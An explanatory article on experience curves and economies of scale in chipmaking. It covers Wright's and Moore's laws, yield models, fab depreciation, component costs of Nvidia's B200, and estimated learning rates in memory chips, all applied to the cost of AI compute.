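# Experience curves, economies of scale and the cost of AI compute

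## What is an experience curve, and what is the cost of compute?

An experience curve shows how a product's unit cost changes with the total number of units ever made. For many manufactured goods, unit cost falls by roughly the same percentage each time that total doubles. Transistors, the tiny electrical switches used to build computer chips, have followed this pattern since the 1950s.

Spending on the chips that train and run AI systems has reached hundreds of billions of dollars, which gives the experience curve, an old idea from industrial economics, a new use. If the world doubles its spending on AI hardware, the extra production should lower the cost of computing by bringing experience, larger factories and money for research. The extra spending also raises prices, because buyers compete for the output of factories that take years to build. Cost can fall while prices rise because they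 are different quantities, and "compute", the industry's shorthand for computing power, has several of each.

### From aircraft to transistors

Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published the classic curve in 1936. He plotted the cost of an airplane against its place in the production sequence, and the graph looked like a straight line on logarithmic axes. He had little data. According to Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, one series ended before the 150th airplane and another before the 40th. The claim was also narrow. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer describe it as a conjecture about a given model of airplane built in a given plant.

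Military contractors already expected the labour hours in repetitive work to fall by 10 to 15% with each doubling of experience. The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) extended this idea to total cost. Its founder, Henderson, recalled in *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)* that the firm coined the term "experience curve" for this in 1966. BCG's main evidence came from semiconductors. It compared price data from a trade association with the industry's accumulated volume and found that some prices, after inflation, fell steadily by about 25% with each doubling of volume. Others stayed flat for long periods and then dropped steeply. Makers may have kept those prices up while their costs were falling, but price data alone cannot confirm this.

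Texas Instruments used the experience curve to set prices. Morris Chang, who ran its integrated-circuit business and later founded the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, described this work with BCG in the Computer History Museum's *Oral history of Morris Chang* (2007). In the late 1960s the company began cutting prices every quarter, even when the market did not demand it, which many people thought foolish. Its market share kept growing, although Chang considered its new products just as important as the price cuts. According to the industry site SemiWiki, Texas Instruments would take the actual cost of the first 1,000 units of a transistor, forecast the cost at 100,000, and sell at a loss early on to win the market. If costs fell 25% with each doubling of cumulative output, the forecast would be about 15% of the starting cost.

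Chipmakers rarely disclose their cost per unit, so published chip cost curves usually plot revenue per unit instead. When a company sets prices based on the cost it expects next year, revenue per unit is only a rough guide to its current production cost.

### Wright's law and Moore's law

Wright's law is the claim that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative output. In symbols:

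cost = a × X^(−b)

Here X is cumulative output, a is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how steeply cost falls. Doubling X multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), whatever X was to begin with. The percentage fall per doubling, or learning rate, is therefore 1 − 2^(−b).

With a learning rate of 20%, 2^(−b) is 0.8 and b is about 0.32. Ten doublings reduce unit cost to 0.8^10, or about 11% of its starting value, but they require 1,024 times the cumulative output. Going from one thousand units to two thousand cuts unit cost by the same proportion as going from one billion to two billion. Costs can therefore fall quickly for a new product, which needs few additional units to double its cumulative output, while an older product's output has to keep growing exponentially for its cost to keep falling at the same rate.

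Some analysts apply the formula to the average cost of all units so far, and this choice affects the result. In the US Government Accountability Office's example, *Cumulative Average Formulation*, the first 10 units cost an average of $100 each. If that average falls by 10% with each doubling, the first 20 units average $90, so the second 10 must have averaged $80.

Doubling annual spending does not double cumulative output (X). Suppose an industry has made 100 units in its history and now makes 50 a year. If it makes 100 next year, cumulative output reaches 200 instead of 150. With a 20% learning rate, the extra units lower unit cost by about 9%. This assumes that twice the money buys twice the units, but it buys fewer if the price rises.

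Unlike an experience curve, Moore's law measures progress against time rather than cumulative output. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then research director at Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five data points for the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component. He projected that this number would double every 12 months, reaching 65,000 by 1975, according to the Computer History Museum's online history page *1965*. He later revised the pace to a doubling about every two years. "Moore's law" now usually means the regular doubling of transistors per chip, but it can also mean a steady yearly fall in the cost of a transistor. The book chapter *Measuring Moore's Law* puts that fall at an average of 20 to 30% a year while it lasted.

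Wright's law and Moore's law are hard to tell apart in data. If cumulative output doubles every year and the learning rate is 20%, cost falls by 20% a year, so it follows time as closely as it follows output. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) shows that the two laws are observationally equivalent whenever cumulative output grows at a constant rate. Their predictions differ when the rate of production changes. Wright's law, read as cause and effect, implies that making more chips lowers their cost sooner, while Moore's law implies that cost falls at the same pace however many are made.

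### Four reasons for a falling cost

Wright's law is a description, and at least four processes could produce it.

Learning by doing is the reduction in cost that comes from production experience, as workers get quicker and engineers find out which steps go wrong. Economies of scale are savings from a higher current rate of production, regardless of how much the factory has made before. A plant that makes a thousand units a week can spread the cost of an expensive machine over more units than a plant that makes ten. Research and development can lower costs by improving the design or process, even without much production experience. Inputs such as materials, machinery and energy can also become cheaper for reasons outside the factory.

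Wright's explanation mixed some of these. He listed more proficient workers, fewer disruptive changes, set-up time spread over more units, and tooling that let less skilled people do the job. Mishina points out that this closely matches Adam Smith's account of the pin factory, which is about scale. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, counts only one of Wright's three explanations as unambiguously organisational learning.

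Mishina's own case, the B-17 bomber, illustrates the difficulty. In September 1941 Boeing's Seattle plant delivered five of the production version, at an average of 142,837 direct labour hours per airframe. By August 1944 the figure was 15,316. A simple fit gives a high learning rate, with hours falling 27.9% per doubling of cumulative output. But monthly output had also risen from 5 airplanes to a peak of 362, so scale could explain much of the decline. Boeing then began converting the plant to another bomber and cut B-17 production. In December 1944 it delivered 100 B-17s at 21,357 hours each, although cumulative output was higher than ever. The conversion may be partly responsible for the increase, but a curve based only on cumulative output cannot account for it.

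Research and learning are also hard to separate. In 1958 Chang ran a transistor production line at Texas Instruments where almost none of the output worked. He kept changing the process recipe, guided by calculations from device physics, until the yield, the share of output that works, reached 25 to 30%. This was both learning from production and applied research. Lafond and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, also describe an indirect link in which experience may lead a firm to expect larger sales, which gives it a reason to pay for research.

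These distinctions matter for predicting how an AI spending boom is likely to affect the cost of compute. Savings from scale may disappear when orders fall, but a better process remains available. A fall in input prices that would have happened anyway is not an effect of the boom.

### From a design to a working server

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the large amounts of parallel arithmetic that AI models need. A company such as Nvidia designs the chip for a particular node, or generation of manufacturing technology. Designing a leading chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS. The company then sends the layout to a fab, a factory that processes silicon wafers, which are usually discs 300 mm across. Machines there coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, expose it to ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, and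 etch away part of the material beneath. The fab repeats this layer after layer, over hundreds of steps.

Another plant usually cuts the wafer into rectangular dies and tests them. Advanced packaging then joins the processor dies that pass to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold data close to the processor and supply it quickly. The finished module goes into a server, which is installed in a data-centre rack with networking, power and cooling.

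Very few companies can do the hardest parts of making AI chips, and output can grow only as fast as the slowest part allows. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines.

The processor itself turns out to be a small part of the bill. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down one of Nvidia's recent chips as follows, with the last component here worked out as the remainder:

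| Part of a B200 module | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory (192 GB) | $2,900 |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 |
| Losses from failed packaging | $1,000 |
| Two processor dies | $900 |
| Power delivery, board, assembly and testing | about $500 |
| Total | about $6,400 |

The packaging losses are the least certain item, with a range of $420 to $1,700. They are large because a module that fails at this late stage is scrapped along with its good dies and memory.

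The module would therefore be less than a fifth cheaper even if the processor dies cost nothing. A learning curve for transistors in logic chips covers only the cost of those dies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) grew from about half of component spending by the four leading US chip designers at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025.

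### Cost, price, rent and the price of an answer

Much of Nvidia's $6,400 cost consists of the prices its suppliers charge, which include their profit. For example, Epoch AI works out the packaging figure from TSMC's revenue, not from TSMC's costs. If a supplier learns to produce more cheaply but doesn't lower its price, Nvidia's cost stays the same.

Reported selling prices for Nvidia's B200 run from $30,000 to $40,000, so the markup, the ratio of price to the cost of producing one more unit, is roughly five or six. The gap between price and cost is not all profit, since the manufacturing estimate leaves out research and software. Still, the high markup limits how much buyers gain from cheaper production. A 20% fall in manufacturing cost would save Nvidia about $1,300 a module, and if Nvidia passed on the full saving, the price would fall by 3 or 4%.

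Many users of AI chips rent them instead of buying them, and pay by the hour for each chip. The rental rate has to cover expenses that Epoch AI leaves out of its component costs, such as networking, host processors, cooling, land and the building. It also depends on demand. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the rate on one-year contracts for the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. Most of those chips were made long before, so manufacturing costs did not cause the increase. At the higher rate, renting an H100 continuously for a year costs about $20,600, while Epoch AI estimates that buying one in 2025 cost $26,000 without its server.

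AI companies usually charge for a model's output by the token, a fragment of text, and the price of that output has fallen far faster than any hardware price. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on benchmark tests dropped by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year for frontier models. According to Epoch AI's figures, the performance that an average dollar of AI chip spending buys grew by only about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. Cheaper chips therefore leave a factor of roughly three to seven a year unexplained. Models that need less computation for the same result could explain some of the rest. Falling token prices are therefore poor evidence of an experience curve in hardware.

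### Why the unit matters

Nvidia launched its P100 chip in 2016 at $5,700 and the H100 in 2022 at $34,000. The price per chip rose about sixfold, but Epoch AI calculates that the H100 performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar, so each operation costs about 94% less. The choice of unit also matters for X in Wright's law, which could count chips, transistors or units of computing capacity. Each count gives a different learning rate for the same industry.

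For AI, the most useful unit is usually price-performance, the computing performance that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. Simply counting operations per second can overstate hardware progress, because AI developers have learned to work with shorter, less precise numbers, and halving the length of a number roughly doubles the operations a chip can do in a second. Epoch AI therefore multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so doubling the speed by halving the length doesn't raise measured performance. By that measure, Nvidia's GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the P100 at about 5.5 times the inflation-adjusted price, or about 37 times as much performance per dollar. These are peak performance figures from specification sheets, and real workloads can fall well short of them.

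Measuring the cost of compute requires defining the dollars as carefully as the operations. In Epoch AI's data for late 2025, Google's TPU v6e offers about two and a half times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300. But Epoch AI uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners as the cost of the TPU, and what customers pay Nvidia as the cost of the GB300, so part of the gap is Nvidia's markup.

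## How do experience and scale make a chip cheaper to produce?

A fab processes whole wafers, and chipmakers generally take a wafer to cost the same however many dies it holds. Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, use this to work out the cost of a single die:

cost per working die = wafer cost / (dies per wafer × yield)

Experience mainly raises the yield, which is the share of dies on a wafer that work, while scale mainly lowers the cost of the wafer. The cost of each working die is the cost of the wafer divided by the number of dies that work. If a fifth of the dies fail, each working die costs 25% more than if they had all worked. The total number of dies on a wafer depends on the size of the die and of the wafer.

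AI processors use very large dies. The hardware database TechPowerUp lists the die in Nvidia's H100 at 814 square millimetres, or about 8 square centimetres. A 300 mm wafer has an area of 707 square centimetres, equal to 88 dies of 8 square centimetres, but only about 65 fit because rectangular dies leave gaps around the edge of the circle. The same wafer holds roughly 640 dies of 1 square centimetre.

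Shrinking the circuit fits more dies on each wafer. According to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's A13 process, due in 2029, will shrink the dimensions of its A14 process to 97%. Since 0.97 squared is about 0.94, the same circuit will need about 6% less area, a gain that comes from research rather than from making more wafers.

### Why yield matters more for a large die

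Some wafers never reach the end of the process, because a machine runs the wrong recipe or someone damages them. On the rest, particles, scratches and stray metal ruin individual dies. Defect density is the number of these faults per square centimetre. Leachman (2014), in *Yield Modeling and Analysis*, derives the simplest link between defect density and yield for an engineering course at Berkeley. Suppose that defects land at random and that a single one ruins a die. A die of area A then has A × D defects on average, where D is the defect density. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard description of random counts, the chance that a die has no defects at all is

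yield = exp(−A × D)

At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, an 8 square centimetre die has four defects on average, and about 2% of these dies work. Cutting the defect density to 0.1 raises the yield to 45%. On a wafer with 65 of these dies, the number that work rises from about one to 29, so the cost of each working die falls by 96%. The same cut in defect density raises the yield of a 1 square centimetre die from 61% to 90%, which lowers its cost by a third.

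These densities are realistic. AnandTech's *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’* describes a density below 0.5 as usually good and reports that TSMC's 7 nm process reached 0.09 only three quarters after high-volume production began.

However, the simple formula exaggerates the gain for large dies. Leachman explains that real defects tend to cluster, so several can land on one die and leave others clean. His notes give alternative formulas in which the defect density varies across wafers. Murphy's formula, ((1 − exp(−AD)) / AD)², allows for moderate variation, and the Seeds formula, 1 / (1 + AD), allows for more. The table applies each formula to the same fall in average defect density, from 0.5 to 0.1.

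| Formula | Yield of an 8 sq cm die | Yield of a 1 sq cm die |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson (no clustering) | 2% to 45% | 61% to 90% |
| Murphy | 6% to 47% | 62% to 91% |
| Seeds | 20% to 56% | 67% to 91% |

The choice of formula hardly changes the estimated fall in cost for the small die, but for the large one it could make the fall 96%, 87% or 64%. A fab can estimate the clustering of defects from its own records, but an outsider can't estimate it from the yield and die area alone.

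Chip designers also reduce the damage from defects by including spare parts. The full H100 die has 144 processor cores ("streaming multiprocessors" in Nvidia's terms), according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches Hopper H100, World's Largest AI And Compute Accelerator*. The main version uses only 132, so Nvidia can disable faulty cores and still sell the chip. The cloud vendor Spheron says in *NVIDIA H100 Specs* that dies with too few working cores for this version can be sold as a cheaper one with 114.

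As a rough calculation, suppose the cores cover 5 of the die's 8 square centimetres, and that disabling a core deals with any defect inside it. Only the other 3 square centimetres then have to be perfect, so the simple formula gives a yield of 22% at a defect density of 0.5 and 74% at 0.1. Reducing the density from 0.5 to 0.1 now lowers the cost of a working die by 70% instead of 96%, because the design already saves many of the dies that better manufacturing would have saved. The drawback is that every H100 of the main version has 8% of its cores disabled, even if its die is flawless.

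High-bandwidth memory has its own yield problem, because each stack contains many dies and one bad layer can spoil it. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, warns that memory dies that look healthy on their own can produce a much lower yield once stacked. If a stack has twelve layers and each succeeds 95% of the time, only 54% of stacks work. At a 99% success rate per layer, 89% would work. Since memory accounts for nearly half of the production cost of Nvidia's B200, learning to stack it more reliably could save more than further improvement in the processor dies.

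### Learning takes engineers as well as volume

*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hatch and Mowery, 1998) found that the learning curve came from deliberate work to improve yields and cut costs, and was not an automatic result of making more wafers. In an earlier account of this research, Appleyard and colleagues reported that a new process improved faster when the fab assigned more engineers to experiments and to organised problem-solving. Their work was particularly important for faults that arise when a manufacturing step exceeds its physical tolerances. These faults are common in new processes, which engineers don't yet understand well.

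Part of raising yield is looking for patterns in where dies fail. In one of Leachman's examples, covering 755 wafers, 43.1% of dies worked on average, but the best position on the wafer had a yield of 57%. Dies near the edge did especially badly. Leachman estimates that the average yield would have been 51.8% with only random defects, so removing all the patterned losses would have made each working die about 17% cheaper. He and Neil Berglund surveyed fabs at five companies in 2002 and 2003, and found that patterned losses were about as large as random ones over the life of a process. Engineers can usually reduce patterned losses faster, because the pattern helps them find the cause. Reducing random defects requires cleaner equipment and a cleaner process.

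Volume still helps, since it gives engineers more to study. *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Bohn, 1995) explains that ordinary variation in a process can hide the result of an experiment, so plants with less variation can learn more effectively. Running the experiment on more wafers also helps separate a real improvement from chance. TSMC describes production volume and product variety as the main drivers of faster defect reduction, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*. TSMC has more volume than its rivals, so it has an interest in making this argument to customers. But its claim is compatible with Hatch and Mowery's finding if production exposes the faults and engineers then work out how to remove them.

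Some of this learning happens before any chips are sold. In July 2026 TSMC reported a yield close to 90% on a memory test circuit made with its A14 process, which is due to enter volume production in 2028. A test circuit is much easier to make than a large AI processor, but the result still reflects years of experiments that don't show up in a count of chips sold.

Introducing a new process into a busy fab can make its existing products more expensive. Hatch and Mowery found that new processes draw scarce engineers away from the old ones, which disrupts the learning already under way. Appleyard and colleagues add that a badly managed introduction can reduce both yield and output across the fab, and they expect more harm when several processes are introduced at once. Some knowledge is also lost in the transfer from the development site, because it is specific to the machines and conditions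 there. Companies did better when they had a dedicated development fab, placed it near the production fab and used identical equipment in both.

A company may have good reason to start production before its process works well, while its chips are still expensive, and to do much of its learning in the factory. Appleyard and colleagues simulated the costs of waiting, using data on eight processes for making 4-megabit memory chips, and found that the revenue lost by entering late outweighed the extra costs of a poor initial yield. Those extra costs could still be large. A die would have cost $15 with no yield losses, and one early producer with a poor yield paid almost $14 more per working die than the best producer. After three years, the gap between producers had narrowed but not closed.

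These studies cover processes from the 1990s, so their numbers don't transfer to current AI chips. The shortage of experienced engineers may still limit how much chipmakers can learn from a spending boom. TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026) reports that TSMC planned to bring five 2 nm fabs towards mass production in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* calls even three at once highly uncommon. But TSMC is copying one process several times, which should demand less from its engineers than introducing five different ones. According to Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026), the fabs use identical recipes and tools, so engineers can apply a correction found at one site to all of them. TSMC says 2 nm yields are improving faster than 3 nm yields did. Its 2025 chart gave weaker support for this, because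 Tom's Hardware described the fall in defects as closely matching the earlier node's.

### Spreading the cost of a fab over more wafers

A fab's machines cost the same whether they are busy or idle. Accountants spread this cost over the years the company expects to use the machines, and each year's share is called depreciation. TSMC's *2025Q4 Consolidated Financial Statements* list a useful life of five years for machinery and 10 to 20 years for buildings.

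The consultancy International Business Strategies estimates that a leading-edge 2 nm fab with a capacity of 50,000 wafers a month costs about $28 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab*. Bajarin estimates $28 to $30 billion for the same capacity. Dividing $28 billion evenly over five years gives $5.6 billion a year. The last row of the table is based on an assumed 29 working dies per wafer, as in the earlier example with a defect density of 0.1.

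| | Full utilisation | 60% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers a year | 600,000 | 360,000 |
| Depreciation per wafer | $9,300 | $15,600 |
| Depreciation per working 8 sq cm die | $320 | $530 |

Running at 60% of capacity raises depreciation per wafer by two-thirds. The dollar amounts per wafer are somewhat too high, because part of the $28 billion pays for buildings that last longer than five years. If buildings account for a fifth of the total and last 20 years, depreciation per wafer is about $7,900 at full capacity and $13,200 at 60%, which is still an increase of two-thirds.

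This difference matters more to the fab's owner than to the buyer of an AI chip. Low utilisation would add about $430 to the cost of a module with two large dies, which is small compared with the $30,000 or more that Nvidia charges for a B200.

TSMC as a whole recorded NT$680 billion (New Taiwan dollars) of depreciation in 2025, equal to about 44% of its cost of revenue, although some of it belongs to research and other activities outside production. Depreciation rose by 4% from the previous year while revenue rose by 32%, so its share of revenue fell from 23% to 18%. Better use of existing fabs could explain part of this fall, but so could higher prices or a shift towards more expensive wafers. TSMC cited utilisation as one reason its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose by 1.5 percentage points to 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026.

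However, a new fab raises average costs at first. Depreciation starts when the equipment is ready for use, even if the fab is still producing few wafers, with low yields. TSMC expected the rapid expansion of 2 nm production to lower its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026. If an AI boom leads chipmakers to open many fabs at once, their average costs may therefore rise before they fall.

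Machines that still work after five years add no further depreciation, so the wafers they process look cheaper in the accounts. The actual saving comes from not having to buy replacements, since the company paid for the existing machines long before. For example, TSMC is converting some 5 nm tools to make 3 nm wafers, which adds scarce 3 nm capacity for less than the price of a complete new set of tools. Bajarin reports that 60 to 70% of equipment was reusable at the last major transition, but expects far less reuse at 2 nm, where the transistors have a different structure.

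### Design and masks

Before a chip designer can sell any chips, it has to pay engineers to develop and check the design, and pay for a set of patterned masks for the fab's lithography machines. Neither cost depends much on how many chips the company then makes.

Suppose the design and masks together cost $500 million. If the company sells 100,000 chips, each has to bring in $5,000 to cover this cost. At one million chips, each has to bring in $500, and at two million, $250. Each further doubling saves fewer dollars per chip, but the saving never reaches zero.

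A larger market can make an AI chip cheaper to supply even if its manufacturing cost stays the same, because the design cost is spread over more chips. If a boom doubles sales of an existing chip, the design cost per chip halves. But if the boom leads Google, Amazon and others to develop more chips of their own, each company has to pay for another design and spread that cost over its own volume.

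Reusing old designs limits the expense. TSMC made the design rules of its N3C process compatible with those of earlier 3 nm versions, so customers can reuse existing circuit blocks with little extra work. A completely new node requires much more redesign, and sales of the new chip have to cover the cost.

### Larger wafers, larger plants and shared fabs

Larger wafers once cut the cost per die by about 30%, according to *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024). A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200 mm one. If it holds 2.25 times as many dies and each die costs 30% less, processing the larger wafer costs only about 58% more. Many steps, such as cleaning or baking, treat the whole wafer at once and don't take 2.25 times as long. Lithography gains less, because the machine exposes the wafer one small area at a time.

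A larger wafer wastes less of its area at the edge, which benefits large AI chips more than small chips. About 24 dies of 8 square centimetres fit on a 200 mm wafer, compared with 65 on a 300 mm wafer, or 2.7 times as many. But leading fabs already use 300 mm wafers, and making more of them does not repeat this saving. Another such gain would require the industry to adopt a larger wafer and replace much of its equipment.

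Larger plants also save money, up to a point. A plant's "minimum efficient scale" is the smallest output at which it gets close to its lowest possible unit cost. In a fab, this depends partly on matching machines that work at different speeds. Suppose one type of machine can handle 10,000 wafers a month and another 15,000. A plant that makes 10,000 wafers a month leaves the second machine idle a third of the time. A plant that makes 30,000 can use three of the first type and two of the second, all at full capacity. A plant that makes 60,000 needs twice as many of both, so its machine cost per wafer is the same as at 30,000.

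A real fab has many more types of machine, some very expensive. ICLE's *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*, a white paper from a law and economics research centre, puts the price of the newest lithography machine at more than $400 million. Matching the capacities of such machines takes a large plant, which also spreads the cost of the cleanroom and support staff over more wafers. Cost analysts commonly use a fab making 50,000 wafers a month as their standard, but that doesn't show that costs stop falling at that size. TSMC expands by adding fab phases, each a separate block of capacity. This suggests that most of the savings don't require putting all production in one building, though limits on land, power and construction could also explain the choice.

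Location can affect the cost of a fab more than size does. SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm Fab Costs* describes an earlier plan for Arizona that would have cost $40 billion for a capacity of 50,000 wafers a month (20,000 at 5 nm and 30,000 at 3 nm). At Bajarin's figure for 5 nm and International Business Strategies' figure for 3 nm, the same mix would cost about $18 billion. The estimates may not cover the same expenses, but the twofold difference is hard to attribute to plant size because the capacity is the same. TSMC also expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and 3 to 4 later.

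A foundry, or contract manufacturer, such as TSMC can reach an efficient size by combining orders from many customers. If a phone company needs 50,000 wafers a month in autumn and 30,000 in spring, and an AI chip designer needs the reverse, separate fabs would need a total capacity of 100,000 and would use only 80% of it on average. A shared fab could serve both with a capacity of 80,000 and stay full all year. ICLE argues that this pooling is a major reason for the foundry model's success, because it keeps expensive tools busy and spreads research costs over many customers. Different customers' chips also expose different faults in the process, which helps raise yields for everyone.

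The AI boom may weaken this protection against idle capacity. In the second quarter of 2026, high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, accounted for 66% of TSMC's revenue. Revenue from that category grew 20% from the previous quarter while smartphone revenue fell 4%, so growth in one made up for the decline in the other. If AI orders fell sharply, the remaining third of the business would be much less able to fill the gap.

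Equipment makers learn from the fabs that use their machines. When engineers find out why a tool drifts out of tolerance, its manufacturer can correct the next model or update machines already in use. Other fabs then benefit from the first fab's experience. TSMC plans its capacity with tool suppliers well in advance, which gives them time to prepare. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that input suppliers help to spread knowledge between chipmakers in different countries, although they cannot tell from their data how it spreads. A fab gains only if the extra yield or output from better tools is worth more than the tools add to its costs.

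### Once a fab is large and full

The savings from higher utilisation end when the fab has no spare capacity. To double output, the chipmaker then has to build a second fab, which costs another $28 billion and produces another 50,000 wafers a month, so the capital cost per wafer stays the same. Additional customers can't raise utilisation much further, but they still share the cost of research.

Savings from higher yield are also limited, because yield cannot exceed 100%. Reducing defects can make a small die with a 90% yield at most 10% cheaper, and a large AI die with a 45% yield at most 55% cheaper. To keep lowering costs through yield, chipmakers need new processes or larger dies whose problems they have not yet solved. Some experience carries over from one generation to the next. Appleyard and colleagues found that most of the difficult learning in memory chips came with the first design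 of a new family, and that later, smaller versions caused fewer problems. For AI chips, SemiWiki similarly credits TSMC's experience over several generations for better yields on large dies.

Fabs can keep getting more wafers out of their existing machines. According to SemiWiki, TSMC uses generative AI to adjust process settings and uses data analysis to reduce tool downtime. If such improvements raised the example fab's output by 10%, depreciation per wafer would fall by 9%, or about $850. By comparison, moving from a 3 nm fab to a 2 nm fab of the same capacity adds about $2,700 in depreciation per wafer, because the newer fab costs $28 billion instead of $20 billion.

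## How fast do chipmakers learn, and who gains from the learning?

Chips get cheaper as production grows because yields improve and fabs run fuller. In the 1970s and 1980s, the usual estimate was that unit cost fell by 28% with each doubling of cumulative output. Later studies with better data mostly found rates near 20%, but the result depends heavily on what counts as experience. A chipmaker may learn from its own production, its rivals' production, and the earlier generations of chips it made.

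### The 28% figure

In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin and Klenow (1994) traced the 28% figure to a Morgan Stanley newsletter's yearly data on the total output and average price of integrated circuits from 1964 to 1975. After inflation, the average price fell by an average of 28% per doubling of output. The US Commerce Department used these data in a 1979 study. A 1983 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment cited that study and a 1974 magazine article, and Baldwin and Krugman took the 28% figure from the report for their 1988 simulation of trade policy.

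The figure therefore described prices, not costs. It combined all kinds of integrated circuits, and the calculation did not separate learning from other reasons for falling prices. It also seems to have counted only US production. If output was growing faster abroad, world output had doubled more times than US output, and prices fell by less than 28% per worldwide doubling.

Other early estimates varied widely. A Federal Trade Commission study found 24% from nine yearly observations. The economist Andrew Dick found 19% for one generation of memory chips (seven observations) but 7% for the next (six observations). Kenneth Flamm found 36% for a later generation, while Harald Gruber found no significant learning in the same type of memory once he allowed for current output and the passage of time.

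Most of these studies used the market price as a stand-in for cost, which works only if the markup stays the same. The markup on memory chips probably shrank, because one firm would introduce a new chip and later face up to 20 competitors. If cost falls by 20% and the markup by 10%, the price falls by 28%, and in a study of prices alone the whole fall would look like learning.

### Working out cost from price and market share

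Irwin and Klenow studied dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the type that computers use as working memory and that manufacturers now stack to make HBM. They had quarterly data for 1974 to 1992 on the average price of each chip and the shipments of 32 firms. The data covered seven generations, from chips storing about 4,000 bits (4K) to chips storing about 16 million (16M). One generation came in two versions, so there were eight sets of results.

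They had no data on what the chips cost to make, so they inferred it from how firms compete. When a firm makes more chips, it lowers the market price of all the chips it sells. A firm with a large market share loses more from this, so it holds back its output more and earns a higher markup. In the standard model of this behaviour, known as Cournot competition,

marginal cost = price × (1 − market share / demand elasticity)

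Marginal cost is the cost of making one more chip. The demand elasticity is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%, and Irwin and Klenow set it at 1.8 based on earlier studies. A firm with the whole market would then have a marginal cost equal to 44% of the price, while for each of ten equal firms the figure would be 94%. Going from one firm to ten would lower the price by 53% even if costs stayed the same, and the formula would correctly show no learning.

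The formula assumes that firms could have made more chips if they had wanted to. This was plausible for most of the period, since the industry used between 43% and 78% of its wafer capacity from 1978 to 1992. When fabs are full, however, a shortage can raise prices without raising production costs, and the formula would wrongly show a rise in cost. It would therefore give misleading results for the AI chip market during a shortage.

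A 1986 trade agreement shows how this kind of mistake can arise. The agreement led the Japanese government to press chipmakers to cut output. In Irwin and Klenow's estimates, the effect looked like a 25% increase in Japanese firms' costs for two generations of memory. Restricting output doesn't make a factory less efficient, but restricted output and lower efficiency look the same under this method.

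### Why a firm may sell below its current cost

Making a chip today also gives the firm experience that lowers the cost of its later chips. Suppose one more chip costs $10 to make, but the experience saves the firm $3 on future production, after discounting. The chip's effective cost is then $7. With a 10% market share and the same demand elasticity, the firm would charge about $7.40, which is less than the chip costs to make today but still profitable over the life of the product.

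This reasoning mattered in a trade dispute. In March 1986 the US authorities concluded that Japanese firms were "dumping" 64K memory chips in the United States, or selling them too cheaply. Dick argued that the firms were pricing with future savings in mind. Siebert (2002) reached the same conclusion in *Learning by doing and multiproduction effects over the life cycle*. He considered learning of about 28% per doubling enough to explain the 20% dumping margin that Dick had calculated.

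Buyers thus receive some of the benefit of learning before it happens. Goldberg and colleagues estimated how much more chip foundries would have charged from 2004 to 2019 if they had ignored the effect of current sales on later costs. The typical increase ranged from 2% in Japan to 9% in Taiwan. The incentive to charge less weakens as a producer gains experience, because it learns less from each additional wafer. The incentive also disappears when a fab is full, since a lower price can't increase production.

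### Learning from rivals

Irwin and Klenow applied Wright's law to a firm's experience, which they defined as its own cumulative output plus a fraction of everyone else's. They let the data determine the fraction. On average it was 0.28 for other firms in the same country and 0.32 for firms abroad, so roughly

experience = own output + 0.3 × other firms' output

The learning rate averaged 20% and ranged from 10 to 27% across the chips. These estimates allowed for the gap between a chip's current cost and its effective cost, but the fractions were estimated imprecisely. The more precise fractions above come from a simpler version, which assumed that the effective cost itself follows the learning curve. Its learning rates also averaged 20% and ranged from 14 to 29%. Changing the demand elasticity to 1.4 or 2.2 barely affected the average.

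Allowing for a steady trend over time lowered the average learning rate only to 18%, but the rates for individual chip generations changed a lot. The 1M chip's rate fell from 18% to 1%, and the 4M chip's rose from 19% to 32%. The average is more reliable than the rate for any single chip, but even the average doesn't show whether production caused the fall in cost.

A firm learns about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one, but rivals together make many more chips. If a firm has made 10 million chips and its rivals have made 90 million, it has as much experience as if it had made 37 million itself, with 27 million of that coming from rivals. At a learning rate of 20%, doubling its own cumulative output would lower its cost by about 7%, while a doubling across the whole industry would lower it by 20%.

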